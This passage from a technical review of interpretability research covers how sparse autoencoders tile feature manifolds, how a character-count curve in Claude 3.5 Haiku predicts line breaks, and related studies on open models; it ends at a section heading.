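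In such mixtures, the $k$ active latents must represent everything present in the input. Using one latent instead of two on a circle leaves one for another feature, so tiling can help even when $k$ is larger than any single manifold requires.

### SAEs trained on circles and spheres

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) tested whether training finds these solutions. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and plotted the arcs on which each latent fired. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the arcs became shorter and the decoder directions moved closer together. The total loss fell slightly with each increase and levelled off only after dozens of latents.

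The next experiments used hyperspheres, the sets of points at distance 1 from the centre in spaces with more dimensions. These SAEs had a penalty weight of 0.1 and trained for 12,000 steps on batches of 2,048 points. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For dimensions 6 to 8, it fell roughly as $n^{-0.05}$ between 100 and 10,000 latents, so a hundred times as many latents reduced the loss by only about 21%.

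The geometry of the circle suggests why higher-dimensional spheres take so many latents. In eight dimensions, 16 latents (one in each direction along every axis) need an average L1 sum of 2.33 to reconstruct a point at distance 1 from the origin, compared with 1.27 for the four latents on a circle. The minimum is 1 in both cases, so adding latents can reduce the sum by more in eight dimensions. But it takes far more latents for every point to have one nearby, so the sum falls slowly as they are added.

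### When intensity varies as well

All the points in these experiments were the same distance from the centre, which may not be true of real features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes that a multidimensional feature counts as linear only if scaling a point changes its intensity but not its meaning. Each point on the manifold then lies on a ray from the origin, so for weekdays on a circle, the angle gives the day and the radius gives the intensity.

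Michaud and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with radii between 0.5 and 2. The loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. They suggest that the SAE had learned a basis with two latents per axis, one for each direction, because latent activations can't be negative. The JumpReLU SAEs they trained with a tanh penalty could also use many latents on spheres of fixed radius, but levelled off at about two per dimension when the radius varied.

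The loss alone doesn't explain such a large change from a small alteration to the data. At radius $r$, a midpoint has an L1 sum of $r/\cos(\pi/n)$, so tiling reduces the L1 sum by the same percentage at every radius. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies SAE-like dictionaries with ideal activations and no encoder. As such a dictionary gets wider, its best solution splits the data more finely until each ray has its own latent. Points at the same angle lie on the same ray whatever their radius, so this result predicts tiling by angle even when the radius varies.

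The obstacle is probably the encoder. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the plane, that boundary is a straight line, and a line that cuts a short arc off a small circle cuts a longer arc off a larger circle with the same center.

To put numbers on this, suppose a latent's encoder row has length 1 and the latent fires when its reading exceeds a threshold $t$. A point at radius $r$ and angle $\psi$ from the row then activates it when

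$$r\cos\psi > t.$$

The table shows the half-width of the arc on which a latent fires and how many latents in a ring of 24 would fire at once.

| Radius | Half-width, $t = 0.9$ | Active latents out of 24 | Half-width, $t = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | does not fire | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | 26° | 3 or 4 | 90° |
| 2 | 63° | 8 or 9 | 90° |

A ring of latents that tiles the circle of radius 1 does not fire at radius 0.5 and fires far too much at radius 2. The strength of a feature therefore changes which positions a latent fires on.

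Only a threshold of zero gives the same arc at every radius, but that arc is half the circle. Latents of this kind gain nothing from greater numbers. Let $w_j$ be their encoder rows and $d_j$ their decoder directions, and suppose they rebuild every point exactly. Subtracting the reconstruction of $-x$ from that of $x$ gives

$$\sum_j (w_j\cdot x)\,d_j = 2x \quad\text{for every } x,$$

which implies that the dot products $w_j\cdot d_j$ add up to 4. Since each $d_j$ has length 1, the lengths of the rows add up to at least 4. On the unit circle, a latent's average activation is the length of its row divided by $\pi$, so the average L1 sum is at least $4/\pi = 1.273$. Four latents along the axes already reach this value. In $d$ dimensions, the same argument gives a minimum that $2d$ latents reach, which is where the measured curves levelled off.

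This explanation is an inference from the geometry. Michaud and colleagues don't report the thresholds their SAEs learned. If the explanation is right, the biases should be close to zero when the radius varies and clearly negative when it is fixed.

Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so their plateau may not apply to TopK SAEs. Hindupur and colleagues show that a TopK latent fires on a region defined by angle, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies all the pre-activations and leaves their order unchanged. A TopK latent can therefore cover the same short arc at every radius. In a real activation vector, however, other features also contribute to the pre-activations, so scaling only one feature can change their order.

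### Competition for a limited number of latents

Tiling matters partly because an SAE has a fixed number of latents, and a latent used for a short stretch of one curve can't represent something else. Rare features are the most likely to be left without a latent. Olah points out that an Anthropic SAE had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the language model Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Since each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, he estimates that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found.

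To study this competition, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). Brill asked how a neural network should divide its capacity among many separate pieces of a dataset, which differ in size. The best network spends capacity on the largest piece until spending it on the next would bring more improvement. Michaud and colleagues replace the network's capacity with latents and the pieces of data with features.

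Their version assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy subspaces at right angles. The loss then splits into a sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of latents it gets, $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on it, and $N$ is the width of the SAE. Real features overlap, and phenomena such as feature absorption also break these assumptions, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

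In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present with strength 1. One latent removes almost all the loss on such a feature, and a second doesn't reduce it further. The best SAE with $N$ latents therefore has one for each of the $N$ most frequent features, and a wider SAE represents proportionally more features.

For manifolds, they assume that frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each feature falls with its number of latents as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep reducing the loss for a long time. At the best allocation, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes. The gain on feature $i$ is about $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting this equal for all features gives

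$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

The allocation stops at the rank where $n_i$ drops to about 1, and rarer features get no latent. The effect of widening the SAE depends on whether $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is larger.

| | $\beta$ above $\alpha$ | $\beta$ below $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss falls as | $N^{-\alpha}$ | $N^{-\beta}$ |
| Number of features found grows as | $N$ | $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |

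If $\beta$ is above $\alpha$, adding latents to a manifold soon stops being worthwhile, and most of the added width goes to new features. If $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, the common manifolds keep a fixed share of all latents however wide the SAE becomes. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent in the last row is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1.43. Ten times the latents then find about five times the features, and the most frequent feature takes about a third of the latents. If a feature counts as found when it gets at least one latent, an SAE with a million latents would find only about 7,500 features.

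The total loss follows a power law in both cases. Researchers have measured such power laws for real SAEs, but they can't tell from a steadily falling loss whether the added latents represent new features or divide old ones more finely.

### One manifold among discrete features

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated how an SAE would allocate latents if the most frequent feature were a manifold with loss $n^{-\beta}$ and all others were discrete, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold.

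The rule of equal gains shows how this happens. Take $\beta = 0.05$ and measure frequencies relative to the most frequent feature. With 97 million latents already on the manifold, adding another reduces the loss by $0.05 \times (9.7\times10^7)^{-1.05}$, or about $2\times10^{-10}$. A discrete feature at rank 2.9 million has a relative frequency of $(2.9\times10^6)^{-1.5}$, which is also about $2\times10^{-10}$. Features below that rank are so rare that using a latent for one of them reduces the loss less than using it to divide the manifold slightly more finely.

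The simulation computes the best allocation directly and doesn't train an SAE. It also assumes that the manifold's loss keeps following the same power law up to 97 million latents, while the experiments on spheres used only up to around 10,000 latents.

### Do real SAEs behave this way?

The answer depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Michaud and colleagues don't claim to know either. To estimate $\alpha$, they sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the frequencies fell with a slope of $-0.74$ for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and $-0.57$ for one with about 32,000. They infer that $\alpha$ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if latents correspond to features one to one.

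That reading doesn't match their own formula. If frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, and the measured slopes give an $\alpha$ between $-0.43$ and $-0.26$. The model requires a positive $\alpha$, since otherwise the frequencies of an endless list of features would add up to infinity. The slopes may become steeper at lower frequencies.

Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to feature frequencies if tiling occurs. A feature present on 1% of tokens might be split among 100 latents that fire one at a time, each on 0.01% of tokens. Tiling the most common features flattens the curve, so a shallow slope could result from the very tiling it is meant to predict.

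Their other estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses the rate at which language models improve with size. If that rate reflects how often a model's features are useful, $\alpha$ could be as low as 0.07 or as high as 0.34. With $\beta = 0.05$, the consequences would differ widely:

| $\alpha$ | Features found with ten times the latents |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 9.6 times as many |
| 0.34 | 6.1 times as many |
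| 0.5 | 5.0 times as many |
| 0.7 | 4.1 times as many |

At 0.07, tiling would hardly slow the discovery of new features, even with the slow decline measured on the spheres.

A more direct test is to look for tiling in the dictionary. When many latents share a small manifold, their decoder directions should be close together. Neighbours in a ring of 24, for instance, are 15° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.966. Michaud and colleagues compared each decoder direction with its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were much higher than for random directions, but very few latents had a near-identical neighbour.

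In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. In one SAE with 262,000 latents, every such latent's nearest neighbour was dead (it never fired on over 250 million tokens), so these pairs weren't dividing a manifold between them. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE began to tile some manifold early in training and the L0 penalty then killed one latent of each pair, but they have no firm explanation.

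The test is much better at detecting tiled circles than tiled spheres. If 10,000 directions are spread at random over a sphere in eight dimensions, a typical direction is about 20° from its nearest neighbour, a similarity of about 0.94. Even spacing would put nearest neighbours further apart. The high-dimensional spheres that took the most latents in the toy experiments would therefore produce few similarities above 0.97.

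By contrast, when Michaud and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE with 7,680 latents on one layer of the image classifier Inception-v1, they found that a meaningful fraction of latents had a very similar neighbour. These latents could be tiles or duplicates. Two identical latents with activations of 1 each have the same L1 sum and the same reconstruction as one latent with an activation of 2, so the penalty does little to remove copies. Copies would fire on the same images and tiles on different ones, but cosine similarity can't distinguish the two cases.

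When the radius varies, the loss stops falling after a few latents. Michaud and colleagues regard this plateau as probably the strongest argument that real SAEs avoid the problem, and they cite *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* for evidence that real circular features vary in radius. In the allocation model, the plateau acts like a very large $\beta$, so nearly all the added width goes to new features.

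They are less sure what would happen on manifolds with ripples. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve have nearly parallel activation vectors, which makes them hard for the network to tell apart. Olah suggests that a network may therefore bend the curve through many extra dimensions to separate them. At two latents per dimension, an SAE could then need many latents even for a variable with one degree of freedom. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found dilution instead of capture, so at least some SAEs on real models use more latents on a manifold than a basis requires.

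## Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position on a curve. Ten latents together cover the curve, each active over part of it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced the latents and the curve through the computation that predicts where a line ends. The study first appeared on Anthropic's website in October 2025.

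### Fitting a word on a line

Many emails, court rulings and source files have a fixed line width, so each line breaks before the first word that would exceed it. To predict these breaks, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the line width, and the length of the next word. None of these is in the input. The model receives each token as an ID number, which doesn't give the token's length, and it has to infer the line width from earlier lines.

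In one of the study's examples, the line width is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, so 8 remain. The next word is "aluminum", which takes 9 characters with the space before it, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which takes 4 characters with the space and fits.

To get text with known line widths, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

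### Ten latents for 150 counts

Their dictionary has 10 million latents and comes from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents are shared across several layers. They averaged each latent's activation at every character count and found ten latents in the early layers whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count.

Each of the ten latents fires on a range of counts. For example, one covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases, and they overlap, so two latents are active at most counts.

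Gurnee and colleagues compare the latents to place cells, neurons in mammalian brains that fire when the animal is in a particular location. The widening also has a parallel in brains, which tend to represent larger numbers less precisely. The comparison with place cells applies only to how the latents respond, since place cells are parts of the brain and latents are parts of a dictionary.

As on the weekday circle, a single latent activation can't separate position from length. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the direction of the count representation as the count and its length as the model's confidence in it. They didn't study how Haiku handles uncertainty about the count, so their interpretation of length is untested.

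### A curve in six dimensions

To find the curve, the researchers averaged the layer-2 activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most, captured 95% of their variance. The averages trace a helix-like shape in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

They then rebuilt the activation vectors from only the ten latents. The averaged reconstructions followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

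A simpler test, linear regression, would have missed the curve. It predicts the count from the activation vectors after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. A helix can give the same result as a straight line because it advances steadily along its axis.

A curve that bends through a few dimensions can store 150 counts as vectors of similar length and still separate nearby counts. On a straight line, the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1 to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. The model also repeatedly normalises the lengths of its activation vectors, which brings points far out on a line close together. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid these problems but use 150 dimensions.

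A small example shows how bending helps. Space 150 counts evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 2.4° apart. The distance between them is 0.042. Now give the count at angle $\theta$ four coordinates instead of two:

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos3\theta,\ \sin3\theta).$$

Every vector still has length 1, but neighbours are now 0.094 apart, more than twice as far as before. The drawback is a less orderly pattern of similarities between distant counts.

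| Angle between two counts | Cosine similarity on the circle | Cosine similarity in four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.25 |

In four dimensions, the similarity falls below zero and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and found it among the average vectors, the decoder directions and the weights of probes trained to predict the count. It also appeared in a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest. Haiku's curve is open, unlike the one in the example, but a sum of sines and cosines still describes it well, explaining at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

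### From token lengths to a line break

Haiku computes the character count with attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They start from the length of each token, which the model's input layer represents on a roughly circular curve.

Five heads in the first layer do most of the initial counting. At the start of a line, each head attends to the last newline. After a few tokens, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens instead. One head no longer attends to the newline once the line has about eight tokens. Eight tokens of roughly five characters each make about 40 characters, so the head's output points towards a count of 40. It points towards a lower count if the recent tokens are short and a higher one if they are long.

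The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight ray. The heads switch at different distances from the newline, so their sum is curved. Together, the five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues found that a similar process computes the line width, which is stored on the newline tokens. They didn't determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

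The model then compares the character count with the line width. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and it attends most where their dot product is largest. In the heads that the study calls boundary heads, the query depends on the count and the key depends on the line width.

Before the head's weights act on them, the directions for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. The weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so the similarity peaks close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. As a result, the head attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

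The four-dimensional example shows why one head can do this for any width. If we rotate the first two coordinates by an angle $\alpha$ and the last two by $3\alpha$, every count moves the same distance along the curve. This rotation is a single linear operation, so the same weights can match a count of 42 with a width of 50 and a count of 92 with a width of 100. If counts and widths were lengths along a line, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 42 with a width of 50 and a count of 30 with a width of 70 would both give 2,100, although 8 characters remain in the first case and 40 in the second.

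A single boundary head isn't precise enough. For example, one head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes these cases. This sum traces another curve, which represents the number of characters remaining, and two principal components capture 92% of its variance.

Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions. We can picture them as coordinates of a point in a plane. In the example, "aluminum" is at $(8, 9)$ and "tin" at $(8, 4)$. A word fits if its length is at most the number of characters remaining, so a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't.

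Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average vectors and tested it on individual tokens. It scored a place that needs a newline above one that doesn't about 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the team used the actual next word, while Haiku may have predicted a different one. They also couldn't fully explain how the model handles words made of several tokens.

### Changing the count

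To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers changed it and measured the effect on predictions. In one early layer, they removed the directions that carry the count. The model's loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example, which was 42. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation vector at count $c$, the replacement is

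$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

They did this at the last two tokens of the prompt in three neighbouring early layers, adjusting the earlier token's count to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether Haiku predicted a newline. They got a similar result for the number of characters remaining by replacing the average vectors within the two-dimensional subspace.

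Gurnee and colleagues also changed the text instead of the activation vectors, by inserting the string "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. In files that list changes to source code, "@@" marks a place where counting might start again, and some of the counting heads attend to it as they would to a newline. In the altered prompt, the heads attended partly to "@@", which disrupted the newline prediction. Before the insertion, that prediction had a probability of 0.79.

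They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a newline moderately but left it as the top prediction. The few that lowered it a lot were mostly code symbols, and they tended to be the ones that drew attention away from the newline. This fits the proposed mechanism, but it is weaker evidence than replacing the count directly, because code symbols could also make a line break less likely for other reasons.

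### What each description explains

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same representation. The count can be described by which latents are active and how strongly, or by a position on the curve.

The researchers needed the latents to find the mechanism. They first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress. They didn't know that the model represents the line width separately from the count, or that it stores the width on newline tokens, and they initially probed for a straight line. A diagram of how latents influence one another on the "aluminum" prompt led them to the boundary heads. It also showed several count latents active at once with different strengths, which suggested that the count is represented along a curve.

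The latents also describe steps for which the study found no simple geometry. One late latent fires when the next word is too long for the line, and it makes a newline more likely. Its two largest inputs in the example are a latent for a nearly full line and a latent for saying "aluminum". Other latents fire when the next word barely fits, and they make a newline less likely.

The comparison between count and width is much shorter to describe with the curve than with latents. Suppose ten latents tile the count and another ten tile the line width. Describing one boundary head would then take a weight for each of the 100 pairs, and describing three heads would take 300 weights. In the geometric description, each head rotates the curve by a certain offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of the longer description a "complexity tax". After finding one boundary head, they also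 used the geometry to predict correctly that there would be others, because the output of a single head has too little curvature.

The geometric description also has a drawback, because it requires knowing the variable first. The researchers could compute an average vector for every count because they could label each token with its count. For a variable that nobody has thought to label, they would first need a way to find the latents that belong together.

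### Whether the latents are the model's own units

The interventions are good evidence that Haiku uses the curve, but they don't show that it uses the ten latents as units. The replacement vectors come from averages and principal components, which don't depend on the dictionary. The experiment would have given the same result if the dictionary had divided the counts into twenty ranges, or into ten ranges with different borders.

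A dictionary could reconstruct every point in the six-dimensional subspace exactly without any latents that represent ranges such as "35 to 55 characters". Two latents per dimension, twelve in all, would be enough.

One could test the latents directly by changing the count in equal steps and checking whether the effects are larger at the borders between ranges. There is some reason to expect no such increase, because each boundary head shifts the whole curve by roughly the same amount, including at the borders.

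The latents hardly depend on the dictionary's width, which is the best evidence for them. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found latents with very similar ranges, which gradually widened in each. They call this way of dividing the curve "canonical" and conclude that the ever-finer tiling described by Michaud and colleagues doesn't happen here. They suggest that the start of the line fixes where the ranges begin. A circle has no such point, so any rotation of its tiles works equally well.

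Noise might also limit how narrow a range of character counts each latent covers. The paper's probes for the count have a typical error of 5 characters, so latents for much narrower ranges would have little reliable information to represent.

The comparison varies only the width of the dictionary, keeping the same language model and general method. A sparse objective tends to produce tiling even if the data contain no natural divisions. Repeating the comparison with a different penalty or encoder would show whether the same ranges appear. The agreement is also incomplete. Three latents share a range of about 20 to 45 characters, but one fires at all line widths, another fires more on long lines, and the third fires more near the end of a line.

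### Reproductions on open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same curve in open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged. They also trained linear probes at each layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Newlines predicted | Best $R^2$ of a linear probe | Layer of best probe | Variance in three components |
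|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (Gemma-3 family) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (GPT-2 family) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

Most of these models have a smooth, ordered curve in a few dimensions, as Haiku does. Size doesn't explain the differences in performance, since Pythia-410m predicts far more newlines than the largest GPT-2. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more.

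The details differ from those in Haiku. The count is easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, never in the first two, and three components usually capture what took six in Haiku. Good probe results also don't guarantee good newline predictions. Probes can read the count slightly more easily in Pythia-160m than in Pythia-410m, but Pythia-160m predicts far fewer newlines.

They also looked for latents whose average activation varied with the character count, using public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. Many had a single peak, such as a Llama latent that peaked near 62 characters and a Gemma latent that peaked near 69. The peaks of the top 20 latents in each model covered almost the whole line. In Llama and Gemma, the decoder directions of the selected latents spanned nearly all of the average curve. This check is weaker than the one on Haiku because it uses only the directions, not the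 latents' activations.

Sinii and Balagansky report that automatic labels for these latents, which a language model writes from texts on which a latent fires, sounded plausible but often matched the counting role only partly. They don't give a failure rate. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem when they read example texts themselves. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the differences between them became clear only in tests on text with known line widths. A reader can see the words on which a latent fires, but would have to count characters to notice, for example, that they are all about 60 characters into a line.

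The T-Tech report is informal and provides narrower evidence than the original Haiku study, with no interventions and no search for boundary heads. Because every line has the same width, the character count also determines how many characters remain. A latent that peaks at 62 characters could equally well be responding to the 88 remaining. The Haiku study could separate the two because it used many widths.

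The workshop paper *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) tested whether the pattern extends beyond line breaks. It studied bracket nesting, code indentation, table positions and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, with mixed results.

The bracket depth result looked most like a replication of Haiku's curve, and Bassi and Tomar count it as one. In Gemma-2-2B, 15 of the 20 latents that varied most with depth had a clear peak, and in all three models one principal component captured over 90% of the variance among the average vectors. But in Gemma-2-2B the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, which is far from the direction for depth 0. The single component may therefore mostly separate text inside brackets from text outside them. For the size of numbers, the average vectors needed four or five components,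 and the latents followed no clear order.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much attention heads distort the distances between average vectors, on a scale where 0 means the pattern of distances doesn't change. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. The strongest of these Qwen heads kept the indentation levels roughly in order, as the boundary heads in Haiku do with counts. For the size of numbers, Qwen's score was almost as high at 0.72, but the heads scrambled the order. Bassi and Tomar had SAEs only for the Gemma models, so they couldn't check whether latents tile the indentation levels in Qwen, where the distortion was greatest.

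Their intervention replaced an activation vector's components along three chosen directions with those from a token with a different value. In Gemma-2-2B, this reduced a probe's accuracy on indentation from 93% to 43%, while doing the same along random directions had almost no effect. They point out that this locates the information but doesn't test whether the model uses it to generate text.

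## Days, years and colours in Llama 3.1 8B

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve in Haiku because they could label every token with its character count. An earlier paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* by Joshua Engels and colleagues, searched dictionaries for curves without using labels, by looking for groups of latents with similar decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues later examined how SAEs divide such curves among their latents, using weekdays, years, colours and other variables in Llama 3.1 8B.

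### Circles from similar directions

Engels and colleagues clustered latents in two ways. One method links any two latents whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster, so latents that represent different parts of the same circle should end up in the same cluster. The researchers then rebuilt activation vectors from one cluster at a time and plotted the results.

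In GPT-2, this method produced circles of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years, all in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, another open language model, it produced weekdays and months. The points also varied along another direction, which the researchers interpret as intensity, so the shape is closer to a cone than a circle. They scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters on how poorly each splits into simpler variables, and the three calendar clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They couldn't explain why they found so few other interpretable clusters.

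To test whether the models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then replaced the circular part of the activation vector at the weekday's token with the point for a different day, and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

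For Mistral 7B, they also compared a circle from the SAE clusters with one fitted directly to the activation vectors, both from layer 8. The SAE's circle was slightly less effective at shifting the answer in layer 8, but in layer 6 it still had a strong effect, while the fitted circle had almost none.

These experiments show that the circle encodes the day named in the prompt, but the model doesn't necessarily find the answer by rotating around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the internal result of "6+8=" into a prompt about months, the model tended to answer February. They could not reliably find a circle of months or weekdays at the final token in the layer where the sum first appears.

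### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. The first is capture, in which one small group of latents rebuilds every point. If the manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional space, an SAE captures it at precision $\varepsilon$ when there is a fixed group $S$ of at most $k$ latents such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

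Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The formula leaves out any constant offset, which the decoder bias can supply.

A circle of radius 1 around the origin has $k = 2$. Suppose the decoder bias is $(-1.5,\ -1.5)$ and two latents have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. With activations of $1.5 + \cos\theta$ and $1.5 + \sin\theta$, they reconstruct every point exactly. Both fire everywhere on the circle, and their relative strengths encode the position. Activations can't be negative, so without the bias, two perpendicular latents could explain only half the variance of the points.

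In shattering, the cleanest form of tiling, each latent covers its own range of values. For example, 24 latents have directions spaced 15° apart around a circle, and only the one nearest to the data point fires.

In dilution, each latent also covers a stretch of the circle, but the stretches overlap heavily. If each of the 24 latents fires on points up to 60° from its direction, eight are active at almost every point. Moving 15° around the circle switches one of the eight off and another on.

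| | Latents for the circle | Active at one point | Which latents fire together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | 2 | Both, everywhere |
| Shattering | 24 | 1 | None |
| Dilution | 24 | 8 | Near neighbours, but not opposite ones |

All three can reconstruct the circle accurately, so a low reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the real problem for interpretation, because no small group of latents represents the manifold and no latent covers a section of it alone.

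### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions in the dictionary. Suppose that a manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional space, that $k$ of the decoder directions span exactly this space, and that

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

If the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most $\delta$, an idealised method of choosing activations captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times $\delta$.

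The idealised method replaces the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the latent that best fits the part of the vector not yet reconstructed. It stays within the group of $k$ latents only if no other latent fits the points better. Suppose the group contains only the latents at 0° and 90° in the ring of 24, and the point to reconstruct is at 30°. The latent at 30° fits perfectly, so the method picks it and never uses the group.

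The condition on $\mu$ excludes such rings. For $k = 2$ the limit is $\tfrac13$, but neighbours in the ring have a cosine similarity of 0.97. An absolute similarity below $\tfrac13$ requires an angle of more than 70.5°, so only two latents fit in the plane. Even the basis of four latents along the axes fails, because opposite directions have an absolute similarity of 1.

So for a circle, the theorem assumes a dictionary that doesn't tile it. It shows that the right activations exist for such a dictionary, but not that training will produce that dictionary. The limit is stricter for larger manifolds ($\tfrac15$ for $k = 3$ and $\tfrac17$ for $k = 4$), and a single pair of near-duplicates anywhere in the dictionary violates it. Matching pursuit can also assign negative activations, which an SAE can't. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a dictionary that fails it might still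 capture some manifolds.

### Mixtures of known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues built their synthetic data from 48 manifolds, six versions of each of eight types, and summed points from four manifolds to make each data point. They trained TopK SAEs with values of $k$ (here the number of active latents) from 3 to 25. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they picked the few latents whose directions best explained it, roughly as many as the manifold has dimensions, and checked how much of the manifold's known contribution those latents reconstructed.

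This is the score that peaked near $k = 4$, but fully capturing all the manifolds seems impossible at that $k$. The eight types take 2.6 dimensions on average, so complete coordinates for four manifolds require about 10 active latents. With $k = 4$, each manifold gets one active latent on average, and one latent can't give both coordinates of a point on a circle.

Their other measure grouped latents by which ones fire together. These groups matched the true manifolds most cleanly at a different sparsity, with $k$ between about 8 and 16. The best sparsity therefore depends on whether the goal is good reconstruction from a few latents or recognisable groups.

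### Layer 19

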